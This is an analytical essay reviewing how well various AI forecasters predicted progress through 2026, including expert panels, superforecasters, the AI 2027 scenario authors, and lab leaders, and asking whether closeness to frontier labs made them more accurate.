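In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thought people were updating too fast. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but became less comfortable with them over the next couple of weeks. One objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is weak evidence of how soon AI would then beat experts in every other field. That step might need data that an AI company can't collect on its own computers. If so, METR's findings support the group's SAR date much better than its TED-AI forecast.

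Tadepalli also doubted the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported. If AI made researchers 7 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would be about 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). Losing its best AI models would then slow the company as much as losing 91% of its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli suspected that Anthropic's researchers would not give up that much computing power to keep the models.

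OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, the better models make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so this figure understates the benefit of having AI at all. Researchers at another company may also be getting less out of AI.

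Tadepalli also found people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", noting that some had posted about feeling physically ill over METR's findings. That kind of reaction could spread through a social circle, but it doesn't show that the findings were wrong. A better check is whether the same people move their dates later when they see disappointing data. They had a chance to do so after OpenAI's figures of 18 November, which showed agents failing at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

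*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used those figures and similar ones from Google to argue that progress would be much slower. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons Naam inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieved on the company's real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would take about 20 months to close. Naam thought horizons on real work were also growing more slowly, which could make the delay longer.

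This is a stronger objection to the group's April revision, which depended on time horizons, than to the November one, which depended on how fast Anthropic was improving. Anthropic might also be ahead of the other two companies. Naam could not test this because Anthropic had not published equally detailed data. Naam called its redactions irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress soon.

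The AI Futures Project was still relying on its November dates on 2 December, when Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) cited them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* as a reason to slow AI development. They also saw "remarkable acceleration" in OpenAI's newly published graph of pretraining loss. This evidence comes from a second lab and doesn't depend on METR's judgement, so the speedup at Anthropic looks less like a quirk of one company's measurements. But the graph can't show how much of the acceleration was due to AI, which is the part of METR's estimate that the February 2027 date depends on most.

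## Whether forecasters closer to the labs predicted better

Anthropic's acceleration surprised people both near the labs and far from them, but it was only one case. By late 2026, many ordinary forecasts about test scores, company revenue and AI use could also be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in tournaments about world affairs, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks the error was small. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

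If this ranking measures distance from the labs, the closest forecasters did best. But AI advanced quickly throughout the period, so anyone who expected faster progress would have scored better, whether or not they knew more than others.

### The expert panel

Many of Todd's comparisons use LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier labs. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he is assessing his own forecasts as well as other people's.

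| Question | Forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026. Median expert: 75% by 2030. Median member of the public: 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI can complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3. Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
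| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

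He blames his slow forecasts on two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come just before very large ones. An outsider could have avoided both mistakes using public data.

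Most of Todd's figures agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's own, but two need care. He gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the hardest problems, which already equalled the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. A reader pointed out there that 33% meant five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three. The experts still forecast much slower progress than occurred, but the jump in the score came from very few problems.

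Todd also writes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues disclose that their survey gave panelists a starting level of 2%, taken from an early version of someone else's paper. A later version of that paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If Todd is scoring the same question, people who answered 4% were predicting that the share would double. Measured from 4.1%, it grew by about 40%, so they may have overestimated how fast adoption would grow even though their 4% forecast was too low.

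By spring 2026, superforecasters were also no longer the group that expected the slowest AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. Evidently, people with no special access to AI companies can come to expect progress as soon as experts do, or sooner, once the public evidence is strong enough.

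### Splitting the experts by employer

LEAP comes closest to a proper test of whether distance from the labs matters, because people in different jobs answered the same questions at about the same time. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Groups with nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same scores however AI develops, so working in industry can't have made these experts much more accurate or much more biased.

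The "industry" category can include people whose companies have never trained a frontier model, so its average could hide a difference between the few who work at OpenAI or Anthropic and everyone else. It also leaves out the people this question is mostly about, such as a nonprofit researcher who shares a house with lab staff.

Lab leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most panelists rejected dates that early. The average panelist gave 23% to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, but that figure is hard to compare with the lab leaders' dates because the question asked people to predict what the panel would say in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also revised its report after a reader of its *Introducing LEAP* objected to how the institute had presented the answers.

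No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of AI forecasters by how close they are to a frontier lab. The available comparisons use stand-ins for closeness, such as expertise, job, or how soon a person expects powerful AI.

### An older tournament

Expertise is the stand-in with the longest record. In 2022 the same institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, and by 2025 it knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to do:

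| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

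The AI experts were clearly less wrong. But the tournament also asked about climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups predicted and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

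Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. The most likely explanation is that people who work on a technology tend to believe in it, and AI was the technology that did well. Two climate questions can't establish this, but they are useful because distinguishing inside information from optimism requires cases where progress was disappointing, and there have been few in AI.

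Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the existing trend. Their accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, so predicting next year's benchmarks well is poor evidence that a forecaster is right about 2040.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Another stand-in for closeness is how soon people expect powerful AI. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 participants came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.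 Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

These views are common around AI safety organisations, though nobody recorded how many participants knew anyone at a lab. If their forecasts mainly reflected a general tendency to expect things soon, they should have overestimated most things.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
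|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
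| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |

The forecasters did well on average and erred in both directions, but they were worse at predicting which benchmarks would improve most. When the survey opened, the best scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified, 35% on Cybench, 24.5% on OSWorld and 2% on FrontierMath. The median forecasts implied gains of 27 to 38 points on each. The actual gains ranged from 26 to 48 points, and Cybench, where forecasters expected the smallest gain, had the second largest. People would make roughly these forecasts if they correctly sensed that AI was improving fast but didn't know which abilities would improve most. Four benchmarks are too few to be sure, and the median can hide individuals who predicted the differences correctly.

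The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% to everything. Saying 90% to everything would have scored 0.01. When every development happens, as in the invented example of ten, forecasters who give everything a high probability score better than those who consider each question carefully.

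Revenue was the largest miss, and it is a number that lab staff can look up. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A forecaster with a friend at OpenAI might have known this, but it wouldn't have helped much. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, which nobody could have learned from private accounts for 2024.

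Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the research benchmarks than those who expected them later. Their average score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people with short timelines had generally held better information about the labs, their forecasts for only a year ahead should have been more accurate.

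Some well-connected people did well individually. Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford came 14th. Both are also experienced forecasters, so we can't tell from their rankings whether they did well because of their contacts or their methods.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the news, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. The later group overreacted slightly, but its median was still closer to the result.

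### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* contains dozens of dated predictions by people with friends and former colleagues at the labs. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each measure was moving compared with their scenario. Overall, progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. More data had raised the estimate to about 75% by July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

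These percentages depend a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the less flattering method for their headline figure. They were grading their own scenario, although they published the spreadsheet so that others could check the grades.

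The errors are more informative than the average:

- **Coding tests:** The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was supposed to be worth $500 billion in June 2025. It got there in October.
- **AI's effect on research:** This was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters decided they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.
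- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the scenario was far too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.
- **Governments and the public:** Public concern, as measured by the survey the group had chosen, did not rise at all, which was its largest error. By August 2026 the Chinese government did not seem to have combined the country's AI projects into one effort, as the scenario had predicted for the middle of the year. The group also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security it had expected.

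A simple lean towards early dates could explain the group's mistakes about China, security and public concern, but it doesn't explain the revenue forecast. In those three areas, the scenario depended on the rest of the world noticing AI's importance as quickly as its authors had. People who hear about AI all day could easily misjudge how much everyone else thinks about it. The participants in the 2025 survey made the same mistake about the American public.

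The forecasters' skill also may not come from the labs. Kokotajlo made his reputation with a scenario he published in 2021. Scott Alexander, his co-author on AI 2027, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date might take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Kokotajlo published the scenario a year before OpenAI hired him, so its quality can't have come from working there. Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND.

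### Dated predictions by lab leaders

Lab leaders should have the best information, and some of their predictions are specific enough to score. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked this seven months later, interpreting it generously as a claim about Anthropic alone. Some teams had reached 90%, but across the company AI was writing more like 50% of the code that staff merged into shared projects. By then, Amodei had said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but "not uniformly".

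Redwood estimated that the prediction would take nine to 15 months to come true, which fits Todd's rule that six months turns into six to 18. Amodei's words implied about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Redwood's writer, an outsider, had expected the prediction to fail, as it did, and guessed that they would have given that result slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, an advantage of a little over one bit.

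The evidence for the 50% figure included private conversations with Anthropic employees. In this case, facts from friends at a lab made a forecaster less impressed. But another Anthropic employee told people at a conference that the figure was 90%, which the Redwood writer considers plainly false, so two outsiders talking to different employees could have left with opposite impressions.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has made less accurate predictions. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that this did not happen in 2025, and that in August 2026 Musk predicted AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, again the end of the following year.

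A reader of Todd's earlier essay *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that technology executives habitually push back their predicted dates, citing Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars since 2015. A predicted date that moves back a year every year is good evidence of a bias towards early dates. Anthropic, at least, has not moved its date so far. In 2025 it predicted "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, for late 2026 or early 2027. The company still held to that date when Redwood wrote in October 2025, and the date is now close.

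OpenAI, on the other hand, underestimated its own progress. In 2025 it wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee this. He said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

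OpenAI's statement and several of the others come from *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection by Jessica Taylor, who also wrote *The AI Timelines Scam*. She found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, the opposite of Todd's result. Her own prediction, that AI would still fail at one kind of word puzzle, underestimated it. She said her sample might lean toward overestimates because people who make striking predictions about the next year usually expect something striking. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) deliberately tracks the loudest predictions, and by September only one of the five it had settled had come true. Those that failed include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

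Lab leaders can look slightly or wildly too optimistic, depending on which of their remarks one collects. The panels in Todd's review avoid this problem because everyone answers the same questions, but no panel of lab leaders exists. Even Todd's generous rule allows for a lot of error, since it multiplies lab leaders' estimates by anything from one to three. If it also held over longer periods, "three years" would mean three to nine years.

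The leaders seem to predict worst when the outcome depends on other people changing how they work. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026. Todd had expected both fast technical progress and a mostly normal economy, which is better evidence of judgement than a series of early predicted dates would be.

### Insiders who expected it later

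Forecasters with similar access to the labs have made predictions that differ by decades. If that access gave them decisive information or made the labs' optimism irresistible, their predictions should be closer together.

Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI before he co-founded Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, and he has publicly argued that transformative AI is decades away. Epoch AI cites him as an example of someone with long timelines who doesn't expect slow progress on benchmarks. He and Eli Lifland might predict the same test scores but disagree about how much we can learn from them about real work, and seeing a lab's internal test scores would not settle that disagreement.

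In 2025 Erdil gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. That forecast runs to 2035, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. He would expect the lack of large economic effects. But he took the ten-year scenario seriously because it followed from extending the labs' revenue growth without a slowdown, and that growth has not slowed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July 2026.

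Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry" and that AGI felt about a decade away. His main doubt was about making AI agents work reliably. A year later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. This is faster progress than one would expect from his comments, but the failures on the rest are the sort of problem he had in mind, and his AGI forecast still has about nine years to run.

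FutureSearch, one of the forecasters in the *AI 2027* project, expected the wait for AI that outperforms the best human programmers to be about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to its *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025). One of its reasons was that labs might chase customers instead of using their best AI on their own research. In autumn 2025 it saw support for this everywhere except at Anthropic. OpenAI, for example, was busy with a video app and shopping features.

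That reason has held up poorly. FutureSearch had treated commercial success and faster research as competing goals, but a coding agent serves both. Anthropic sold Claude Code to customers and used it heavily itself, and by August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was running about three days of agent work for every day of human work. The longer estimate could still prove right for other reasons, because no lab has yet announced a superhuman programmer.

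The industry around the labs was not especially bullish either. *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* (Heath, 2025) reports a survey of more than 300 people at a San Francisco conference in late 2025, mostly founders of AI companies, followed by investors. They most often chose 2030 as the year when a committee of experts would declare that AGI had arrived, a declaration that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft then required. That forecast can't be scored yet, and it partly reflects guesses about how the committee would behave. Their median forecast for OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $30 billion, which was too low. Todd's figures imply that it had reached at least $35 billion by July, unless Anthropic's revenue shrank over the summer.

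Heath noticed that hardly anyone at the conference talked about AGI, which had been a major theme two years earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, scepticism about short timelines was widespread in 2025, before many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. FutureSearch made its estimate before this scepticism spread, but Karpathy and the conference audience gave theirs while it was widespread. Some of their caution may have come from social influence too.
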